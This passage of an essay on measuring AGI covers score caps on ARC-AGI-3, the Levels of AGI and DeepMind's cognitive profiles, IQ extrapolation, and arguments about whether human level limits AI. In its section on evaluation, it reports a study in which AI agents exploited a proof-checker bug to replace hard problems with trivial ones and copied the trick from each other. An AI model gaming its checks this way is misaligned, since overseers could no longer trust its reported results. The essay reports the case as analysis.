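and a level that it doesn't finish scores zero. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try actions more or less at random until something works. To save money, the foundation stops a run on a level after five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4%.

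This is the formula in the official scoring software, as given by *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that helps models play such games. The technical paper's text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its printed formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow up to 132%. With the official formula, a level's score stops rising once the AI needs about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

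Each game's score is an average of its level scores, with later levels weighted more heavily (1, 2, 3 and so on). A second limit caps this score at the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, so an AI that finishes every level can get at most 100%. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baseline is 20 actions on each.

| The AI's actions | Weighted average of level scores | Score for the game |
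|---|---|---|
| 20 on every level | 100% | 100% |
| 10 on every level | 115% | 100% |
| 5 on every level | 115% | 100% |
| 10 on levels 1 to 4, then 22 on level 5 | 104% | 100% |
| 10 on levels 1 to 4, level 5 unfinished | 77% | 67% |

Beating the human baseline on one level can make up for a slower result on another level of the same game, but it earns no other credit. The three systems that needed 20, 10 and 5 actions per level therefore get the same score.

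The technical paper sensibly justifies the limit on each level as a way to keep one result from swamping the others. For example, an AI that finds a trick to finish a 20-action level in two actions is ten times as efficient as the baseline on that level. The limit on the whole game stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on easy ones. But both limits also apply when a system is faster because it learned the rules sooner than people did.

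### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers.

With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to select which notes to write down and carry forward from turn to turn. It scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. With Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at a slightly lower reasoning setting and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

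Only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with other models' scores. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. Both of Astra's scores are far above the best score among leading models in March 2026, which was 0.5%.

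The same model leaves room for higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness but almost none with Provider Adapter, so how close the benchmark is to saturation depends on how much help with memory the evaluators allow. In its technical paper, the foundation planned to report official scores without any harness because it thought a future AGI wouldn't need special support. It now publishes both kinds of result.

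The percentage does not show how far Astra outperformed the human baseline on action counts. At its highest reasoning setting with Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6%, although it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A player who only matched the baseline on every level would score 100% and rank above Astra, despite needing about twice as many actions.

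Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, described Astra's result as "effectively reaching human parity". The percentage can't show more than parity, but Astra's action counts are well beyond it. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions even after AI could finish the games. It now considers that gap closed, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world.

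*VISTA* reports the total number of actions alongside the official score, so runs with the same percentage can be told apart. This is an easy improvement, but action counts also have a limit, because no player can finish a level in fewer actions than its shortest solution. If people need 20 actions and the shortest solution takes eight, a perfect player is only two and a half times as efficient as people. The technical paper includes estimates of the shortest solutions for players who already know the rules. Comparing Astra's action counts with these estimates would show how much room is left above the human baseline, which the official score doesn't show.

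The score also measures efficiency only in actions, so it ignores the computing that a model does between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. By cost per game, Astra is still far less efficient than people.

### Do the weights matter?

The AGI score weights abilities equally, though few people would say that reacting quickly and moving a mouse pointer matter as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody knows how important each ability is in an AI. They saw no reason to give on-the-spot reasoning extra weight because, although it predicts people's results on other mental tests well, it may not do so for machines. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

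Equal weights aren't neutral, however, because the weight each part of the mind gets depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Memory makes up three of the ten abilities, and so 30% of the score. A theory that treated it as one ability would give it much less. The weights within each ability also vary. Planning is worth 1% of the score, the same as moving a pointer, while transcribing speech is worth 4%.

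These choices greatly affect GPT-5's score. If only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning counted, its score would be 90%. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would be 51%.

Different weights would not remove the cap, though, so choosing better ones helps only with systems that still fall short somewhere.

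### Averages that hide a zero

A plain average lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Another solution is to combine the results differently. The geometric mean multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. A milder option takes the square root of each result, averages the roots and squares the average. Here is what both would do to the published scores and to three invented systems.

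| System | Plain average | Square-root version | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| Full marks in nine abilities, zero in one | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| 90% of the marks in every ability | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Full marks in every ability | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The geometric mean separates the two systems that tie at 90%, but it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, so it is a poor way to track progress. The square-root version penalises gaps and still shows the improvement. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework (Burnell et al.) avoids the problem by requiring a result above the human median on every faculty.

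Which version is best depends partly on whether a gap disables the whole system. Khoja and Hiscott say a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. GPT-5 is evidence against a strict reading of this, since it did useful work with no long-term memory storage. Models can often work around memory gaps by keeping a lot of text in working memory or by searching for facts they can't reliably recall.

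Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they give an illusion of generality. They argue that keeping everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. That is plausible for long projects, but how much a weak memory limits a system in practice also depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, better management of past information raised a score from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to the model.

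### Human tests in machines

The most fundamental objection is that a test may measure different things in people and machines. Raven's puzzles test reasoning in people because nearly everyone who takes them can see the patterns easily. According to Khoja and Hiscott, models do worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures, but the best ones gain 15 to 40 points and beat most people when given the same puzzles in words. Enlarging a similar kind of puzzle without changing its logic also made models much worse at it. A low score on the picture version may therefore reflect a model's vision more than its reasoning.

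A high score can also mislead, because a model may have trained on similar tests. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an earlier version of the test, in which numbers stood for colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although nobody had named the test or told it which number meant which colour. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training.

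Help designed for particular games can have a similar effect. Researchers at Duke University used a few of the ARC-AGI-3 games to build a harness that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Most people would expect a person who improved that much on one puzzle game to show at least some improvement on the next.

The AGI score includes some protection against these problems. Evaluators give the Raven's puzzles in both forms, keep the questions private, and are supposed to check whether a model still succeeds when they rephrase a question. A result can also be useful without any theory of human intelligence behind it. For example, it is useful to know that a model can't remember what a user told it the day before.

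The step from a list of passed tests to general intelligence is harder to justify. Psychologists can use a small set of tests to predict how a person will do on many others, because data from a great many people show which abilities go together. Making the same kind of prediction about AI systems requires data from AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies from 2024 that found AI systems' results on a variety of tasks to be highly correlated with the amount of computing used to train them. This suggests that many abilities improve together in AI as well, but it doesn't show that they form the same ten groups, or that a model with full marks on the tested tasks would do equally well on others.

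The human data are even less useful for measuring ability above the human range. Psychologists can check whether people who score high on a reasoning test also do better at other difficult tasks. But if a machine answers every question correctly, they have no group of people with the same ability to compare it with, and the test has no harder questions to distinguish it from a better machine.

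## Levels set by percentiles of people, and their single top level

Evaluators can grade a machine by the share of people it outperforms, rather than by whether it meets a single standard. Google DeepMind proposed such grades in 2023 in its Levels of AGI framework, which it revised in September 2025.

### Two axes and six levels

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). To count as general, a system has to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

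| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
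| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence. The 2025 revision kept ChatGPT's rating from September 2023, so the rating doesn't describe current models.

The revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The new name comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who thought it described the level better. They used it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The old name still appears in copies of the first table, such as the one in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

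A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues don't put a number on "most". They expect the percentage to be very high, though probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. For example, a system might be at Level 5 on three of ten tasks, Level 4 on two, Level 3 on three, Level 2 on one and Level 1 on one. It would be Level 2 overall if it had to reach the level on 90% of tasks, Level 3 if 80% were enough, and Level 4 if 50% were enough. The framework doesn't include a set of tests, so anyone rating a current model has to choose the tasks first.

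The levels make it easier to compare other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition, which refers to the cognitive things people can typically do, to Level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Level 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, which would be Level 1 on this scale. Probably no single person reaches even Level 2, because it requires the skill of a median practitioner in most areas, and most people have never learned most skills.

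### What counts as superhuman

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at Level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. They also place AlphaZero and Stockfish at Level 5 because both play board games better than any person.

Some other placements are more surprising. Deep Blue is at Level 4, although it defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's Watson is at Level 2, although it beat two of the strongest human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Shah and colleagues use both systems as examples of superhuman performance. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, and Deep Blue's exact level matters little. But "outperforms 100% of humans" is less exact than it sounds, because evaluators have to decide how many games a machine must play, against whom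 and under what conditions.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligence might have skills that no person has. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large amounts of data, and communicating with animals by analysing their calls, brain waves or body language. A machine that can do something no person can do outperforms everyone at it by definition.

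Any success at a task that no human can do therefore counts as Level 5. A machine that could exchange one greeting with a sperm whale would be at the same level as a machine that could converse with it fluently. The lower levels can't separate the two machines, because they are defined by the percentage of skilled adults that a machine outperforms. No adult has this skill, so the percentage is undefined.

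### Rank and distance

A percentile is a kind of rank, so it shows who is ahead but not by how much. A program that predicts protein shapes slightly better than the best scientist outperforms 100% of humans, and so does one that never makes a mistake.

Below the top, percentile ranks give some idea of the distance between two levels of performance, because some people fall between them. A machine that moves from the 90th percentile to the 99th has overtaken another 9% of the group.

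The levels are also unevenly spaced. Suppose skill at some task follows a normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that roughly fits many human measurements. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. Levels 2, 3 and 4 would start at 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Level 5 starts just above the best person, so its starting point depends on the size of the group. The best of a thousand people would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.8, and the best of 8 billion about 6.3.

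If a million people or more have the skill, Level 4 covers a wider range of ability than Levels 2 and 3 together. Level 5 has no upper limit, and it is easier to reach in a rare skill than in a common one if ability in both follows the same curve. For example, a machine 4 standard deviations above the mean would be Superhuman at something that a thousand people do but only Exceptional at something that a million people do.

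### Extending an IQ scale

One could replace ranks with a scale based on distance from the average, as in modern IQ tests. These set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

This formula can give scores higher than the best person's, but an IQ also corresponds to a share of the population. About 2% of people score above 130. On a normal curve, the best of 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 would correspond to one person in about 76 billion, more than nine times the number of people alive, and an IQ of 250 to one person in about 10²³.

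IQ scores above 195 can't be based on a ranking of actual people. On real tests, the evidence stops at much lower scores. If psychologists set the scale by testing 2,000 people, the highest scorer would typically be at about 150, and any score above that relies on the assumption that the normal curve continues in the same way.

An evaluator could ignore how rare a score is and use the formula as a measure of distance. The result then depends heavily on the scale used to score the original test. Suppose people score 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. System A scores 200, which is 10 standard deviations above the average, and System B scores 400, which is 30 above, or three times as far. If another evaluator uses the logarithm of the points, so that every doubling counts the same, System B is only about twice as far above the average as System A.

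| Unit | Person with 110 points | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | IQ 115 | IQ 250 | IQ 550 |
| Logarithm of points | IQ 114 | IQ 204 | IQ 308 |

The choice of unit matters a lot for the machines, though hardly at all for the person. System B is three times as far above the human average as System A if the evaluators count points, but only twice as far if they use logarithms. Evaluators can't use data from people to decide which unit is right, because both give nearly the same results across the range of human scores.

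### How many people a machine has to beat

Nobody can test all of humanity, so a claim that a machine outperforms everyone has to be based on a sample. A machine that beats every person in the sample may still be worse than some people outside it.

Suppose that a share p of the population is better than the machine. A randomly chosen person is then not better with probability 1 − p, and the probability that this is true of all n people in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

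p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a machine beats all n people, the data support with 95% confidence only that it beats about 1 − 3/n of the population.

| People tested, all beaten | Share of the population that the machine beats, at least | People who might still be better, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
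| 10 | 74% | 2.1 billion |
| 100 | 97% | 240 million |
| 300 | 99% | 80 million |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 24 million |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 2.4 million |

To support a Level 4 rating on a single task, a machine would have to beat about 300 randomly chosen skilled adults without losing to any. If it lost to any, the test would need a larger sample.

Level 5 is far more demanding. If only one person in the world is better than the machine, a random sample will probably miss that person. To reduce that risk to 5%, evaluators would have to test 95% of humanity, or 7.6 billion people.

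In practice, researchers compare the machine with people already known to be the best, rather than searching for the best person at random. Morris and colleagues do this when they mention the world's top scientists. This works well in chess, where players have competed for more than a century to find out who is best. It works less well for comforting a grieving friend or planning a house move, since nobody keeps a world ranking for either. A general Level 5 rating would require comparisons over a wide range of tasks, including many that have no such ranking.

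The bound is 99.7% whether a machine beats 1,000 people narrowly or by a wide margin. Fewer people could probably beat the machine with the wider margin, but estimating how many fewer requires an assumption about how ability is distributed beyond the people in the sample, which raises the same difficulties as the IQ scale.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, proposed a way to make such comparisons in practice. They replace the single level with a profile of ten faculties:

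- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Evaluators would give the system and a large, representative sample of adults the same wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions would be private, and an independent third party would check the tests and results. The profile would then show the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

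A profile shows weaknesses that a single level based on "most" tasks might hide, but each of its ten percentages is still capped at 100%.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so such a result would need further scrutiny. In a footnote, they consider a stronger test, requiring the system to equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that "it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value".

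IQ scores can show how large this uncertainty is. If many random samples of 1,000 people took an IQ test and scores followed a normal curve, the best score would be between about 140 and 161 in 95% of samples. The tenth-best score, which roughly marks the 99th percentile, would be between about 132 and 139. A machine with an IQ of 150 would be above the 99th percentile nearly every time, but whether it beat the best person would depend largely on who was in the sample.

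Testing ten faculties also weakens the sampling bound, because 3/n applies to a single comparison. To be 95% confident about all ten together, evaluators can require 99.5% confidence in each, which raises the bound to about 5.3/n. If a system beat all 1,000 people on every faculty, evaluators could conclude that it outperforms at least about 99.5% of the population on each. That population is adults with an upper secondary education, so the result wouldn't directly apply to anyone else.

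These calculations also assume that the scores are accurate. Burnell and colleagues point out that a model can give very different results when evaluators repeat the same task, and that a test meant for one faculty may partly measure another. They suggest item response theory as one way to calculate the scores. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Such estimates could separate two machines that both beat everyone in the sample, as long as some questions were hard enough that even the better machine sometimes got them wrong. Converting the estimates into percentages of people would remove that difference.

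Many of the tests don't exist yet. When DeepMind announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps.

The list of faculties also comes from research on people, so it may leave out abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and that others can generate images directly. They leave the question of how to identify and include such abilities for future versions. A human sample couldn't be used to grade them because, as with talking to whales, people can't do them.

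### Is one top level enough?

Morris and colleagues can reasonably answer that they were not trying to measure superintelligence. One of their principles is that a definition should focus on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. They wanted a common language for comparing models and anticipating risks, like the standard levels of driving automation for self-driving cars. They associate Level 3 with job losses and economic disruption, and Levels 4 and 5 with many of the most extreme risks. When they wrote the framework, they rated no general system above Level 1, so finer distinctions at the top would not have applied to any existing general system.

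Genewein and colleagues require ASI to outperform large groups of experts, which is a higher bar than Level 5. They make no finer distinctions between levels of AGI and ASI because that is "unnecessary for this report".

This is a good defence of the levels as a guide to progress up to AGI. For narrow systems, though, the top level is already too broad. Ratings show that chess programs kept improving long after they overtook the best players, but there is no higher level for them to reach.

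The defence is also weaker when it comes to risk, as DeepMind's own safety plan shows. Shah and colleagues plan for systems at Level 4 and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They don't treat the best human performance as a limit on AI, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the AI and its supervisor widens. They think people have enough advantages to oversee an AI moderately more capable than they are, even if the same methods would fail with a superintelligence. An AI slightly better than the best person at every task might therefore need different safeguards from one that is vastly better, even though both are at Level 5.

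Morris and colleagues also worry that AI could move from one level to the next faster than regulation or diplomacy can keep up. The levels can't help track this risk once a system reaches Level 5, because there is no next level and progress could speed up or stop without changing the system's level.

Adding another level at the top wouldn't solve this, because evaluators would still need a way to tell how far a system had progressed from one level to the next. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), for example, places "Ultimate AGI" above "Superhuman AGI" and associates the step between them with continuous learning and advances in reasoning, intuition and creativity.

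*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring the size of the lead. To reach its top level, a system has to keep improving itself and outperform groups of experts by a clear margin in every family of tasks. For each family, the margin is

m = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) / standard error

where the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A typical threshold would be m = 2.

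Suppose that the experts average 70 points and the AI averages 72, and that the differences between their scores on each task have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 and the margin is 2, so the AI just passes. With 400 tasks, the same lead gives a margin of 4. The margin therefore depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the lead, and an evaluator could double it by using four times as many.

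The scale then counts the share of families in which the AI reaches the threshold, which again can't exceed 100%. An AI that averaged 90 points would get the same credit as one that averaged 72. The difference between the AI's average quality and the experts' would show that the first is 20 points ahead and the second only two, though this difference can't grow once an AI reaches the highest quality score the test allows.

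## Whether the end of a human scale shows a limit on intelligence

When every score on a scale stops at human level, it is easy to come away thinking that intelligence stops there too. Written out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. No system can score above 100%.
2. A score of 100% means human level.
3. So no system can be more intelligent than a human.

The second step can be read in two ways. If 100% means "human level or higher", the step is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, because some systems at 100% may be far above people. If it means "exactly human level", the conclusion follows but the step is false, because results far above the human standard, such as System B's, also get a clipped score of 100%.

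Chess programs kept improving after they overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the overtaking to 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 and the highest-rated person, Garry Kasparov, had 2,851. By July 2020 the best program's rating was 3,558. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a program with that 656-point lead over Rybka 1.2 would be expected to take about 98% of the points in a match against it. But the share of people outperformed by the best program would have been 100% in both years.

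A cap doesn't show that better performance is possible, either. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, and no player can improve on perfect play. A checkers scale that ended at perfect play would therefore end at a real limit. But researchers needed a proof about checkers to establish that limit, because the scale alone couldn't have shown it.

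### Flattening curves and finish lines

People can also mistake the end of a scale for a limit on intelligence before any system reaches 100%. Scores flatten as they near the top, which can look like slowing progress. *performance trends in ai* (2017), a blog post, originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing. The post now includes a correction, because gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error rate counts as the same amount of progress, image recognition improved at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

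Results from the ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses at what is in a photograph, show how much the choice of scale matters. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the error rates below, and the yearly rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy per year | Fall in error rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
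| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | | |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 6.5 points | 26% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 3.6 points | 34% |

Accuracy rose a little more than half as fast in the second period as in the first, while the error rate fell proportionally faster. Neither scale is right for every purpose, and a curve can also flatten because of a real limit, such as wrong labels on the remaining photographs. So a curve that flattens near 100% is a reason to look at a second measure.

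Switching to error rates doesn't help with a human-anchored score. On ImageNet, 100% accuracy means no errors, but the best human result that AI Impacts found was an error rate of 5.1%, from one trained person who labelled 1,500 images. A score clipped at that person's accuracy would have reached its maximum in 2015, and taking its logarithm would not recover the improvements after that.

A third version of the mistake is to treat reaching AGI as the end of development. If AGI is a threshold, reaching it means only that a system meets a certain description. Fletcher and Khan note that Microsoft treats AGI as a stage on the way to something else. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them, because current models already are. They think the future may be better described as a series of large changes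 than as a single step. A company could still decide to stop at AGI, but that decision about what to build would not show a limit on intelligence.

### Can a system outdo the people it copies?

None of this shows that AI will go beyond human level. Several arguments that AI will plateau at that level have nothing to do with scales and need separate answers.

Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. A perfect prediction of what a person would write is still what a person would write, so one might expect such a model to end up no better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this is correct under certain conditions. If a model copies k experts equally, and each of them faces the same situations, its average result is

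R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the model can't beat the best expert.

The proof assumes that the model picks each option as often as the experts do. But when a setting called temperature is near zero, the model nearly always picks the option with the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in the opening but chooses at random in the endgame, and another does the reverse. Half of the positions are openings and half are endgames, and each has ten legal moves. Each player finds the best move 55% of the time, since (100% + 10%)/2 = 55%. A model that imitates both players equally also finds it 55% of the time, because in every position it gives the best move a probability of 55% and each of the other nine 5%. If the model always plays its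 most likely move instead, it plays perfectly, although neither of the players it learned from does.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on human games from the chess site Lichess, drawn from a collection of about a billion. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without being given a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

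At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached around 1,500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first at about 1,450. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, which a majority vote removes, but that such mistakes don't explain the gap between a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. The stronger players' moves were also less varied in positions common enough to compare, which fits this explanation.

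The gain came mostly from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions.

A model can outperform every person it learned from, so the simple version of the imitation argument is wrong. The experiment shows little more than that. A rating of 1,500 is ordinary for a person, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

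AlphaGo Zero is much stronger evidence on that point, because it learned the board game Go without any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and had it play against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead to improve on them. The network then learned to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. Each improvement to the network improved the next search.

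The original AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against that version, and 89 of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes from the second result that AlphaGo Zero should win more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version would win more than 11% of its games against him. That is a very safe assumption, because the May version had just won a match against him.

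Human examples therefore don't set a general limit on machine ability. Go is unusually convenient, though, because its rules are exact, practice is easy to get, and every game has an undisputed winner. Language models now get some training of this sort too. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks with rewards, have started to need as much computing as text prediction, or more. It is less certain how far this training will improve models in fields without clear rewards.

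Genewein and colleagues also describe a more careful version of the imitation argument, which they call the abstraction barrier. In this version, AI may recombine human concepts faster than any person, but it is doubtful that current systems can form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

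I find this a fair doubt about current methods but a poor argument for a plateau at the level of one person.

No individual with a pre-Newtonian education would have reached general relativity either. It took many people centuries of work with new instruments and experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept that large groups of AI systems might exceed human ability even if the barrier held for each system, and that learning from direct interaction with the world might remove the barrier.

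### Work that people can't judge

AlphaGo Zero didn't need people to judge its moves, but much of the training of language models relies on people to compare answers and reward the better one. If these graders can't tell an excellent answer from a brilliant one, they can't reliably reward the brilliant one.

Graders' comparisons can be useful for training even if the graders can't produce the better answer or judge it reliably. Suppose they prefer the better answer in 55% of comparisons. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, chance would typically move the result by about 1.6 percentage points, so a preference five points above 50% would show up clearly. More comparisons don't help if graders are guessing, and they make the training worse if graders consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

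The best reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A program can verify a formal proof that no person could have found, and an engineer can measure whether a new design uses less power without knowing how the AI arrived at it. AI can also help human graders, for example by pointing out errors.

Automatic checks have weaknesses too, which Genewein and colleagues discuss as the "evaluation problem". They describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported this and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

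Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design feedback that covers general intelligence and still works above human level. Open-ended goals such as scientific progress don't need a fixed answer key, but their results arrive slowly and irregularly. If this problem persists, AI will probably advance unevenly. It could go far beyond people in mathematics and programming, where checks are good, and stay much closer to human level in fields like long-term policy, where even experts struggle to say which advice was right.

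### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can extend their own speed and memory with technology. On this view, a machine could not have a higher kind of intelligence than people have.

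Whether people are universal in this sense is an open question, but a machine could be far above human level even if they are. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person follows the same procedure by hand at one position a minute. The person would need almost two years without sleep to do one second of the program's work, so they could carry out the procedure but couldn't use it to win a game.

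Differences of degree like this affect every measure that sets a time limit or counts finished work. Giving the person a computer would narrow the gap, but the test would then compare a machine with a person using a machine. Deutsch's argument may rule out ideas that people could never grasp even with unlimited time and help, but it is consistent with a system that does a century of human research in a year.

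### Research that gets harder

Progress may also slow because the easy discoveries come first. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues answer that AI could supply the researchers. They estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, rounded down). At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months (10^1.25 ≈ 18), far less time than it would take to train 18 times as many human researchers.

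This calculation assumes that AI can already do the work of a human researcher. Part of the tenfold growth comes from better chips and algorithms, and the research behind them is getting harder. More AI researchers also can't make a chemical reaction or a medical trial finish sooner, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge for physical experiments in general.

Diminishing returns could therefore slow AI a great deal, but they give no reason to expect the slowdown at human level in particular. Discoveries could start to require too many resources well below that level, well above it, or close to it by coincidence.

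### What happened in tasks where machines overtook people

If human level were a natural stopping place, we would expect machines to stop improving near it. AI Impacts has compiled histories of several tasks, showing how long AI took to go from weak to strong human performance.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
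| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Above beginner, by 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the longest record of AI progress both below and above human level. From 1957 to 2006, the best program's rating rose from around 800 to 2,902, or about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020, it rose by another 656 points, or about 47 a year. The early figure is rough, because AI Impacts took it from a graph whose sources it couldn't find, and ratings from different eras aren't perfectly comparable. Still, there is no sign that progress slowed when programs passed the best human players. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance.

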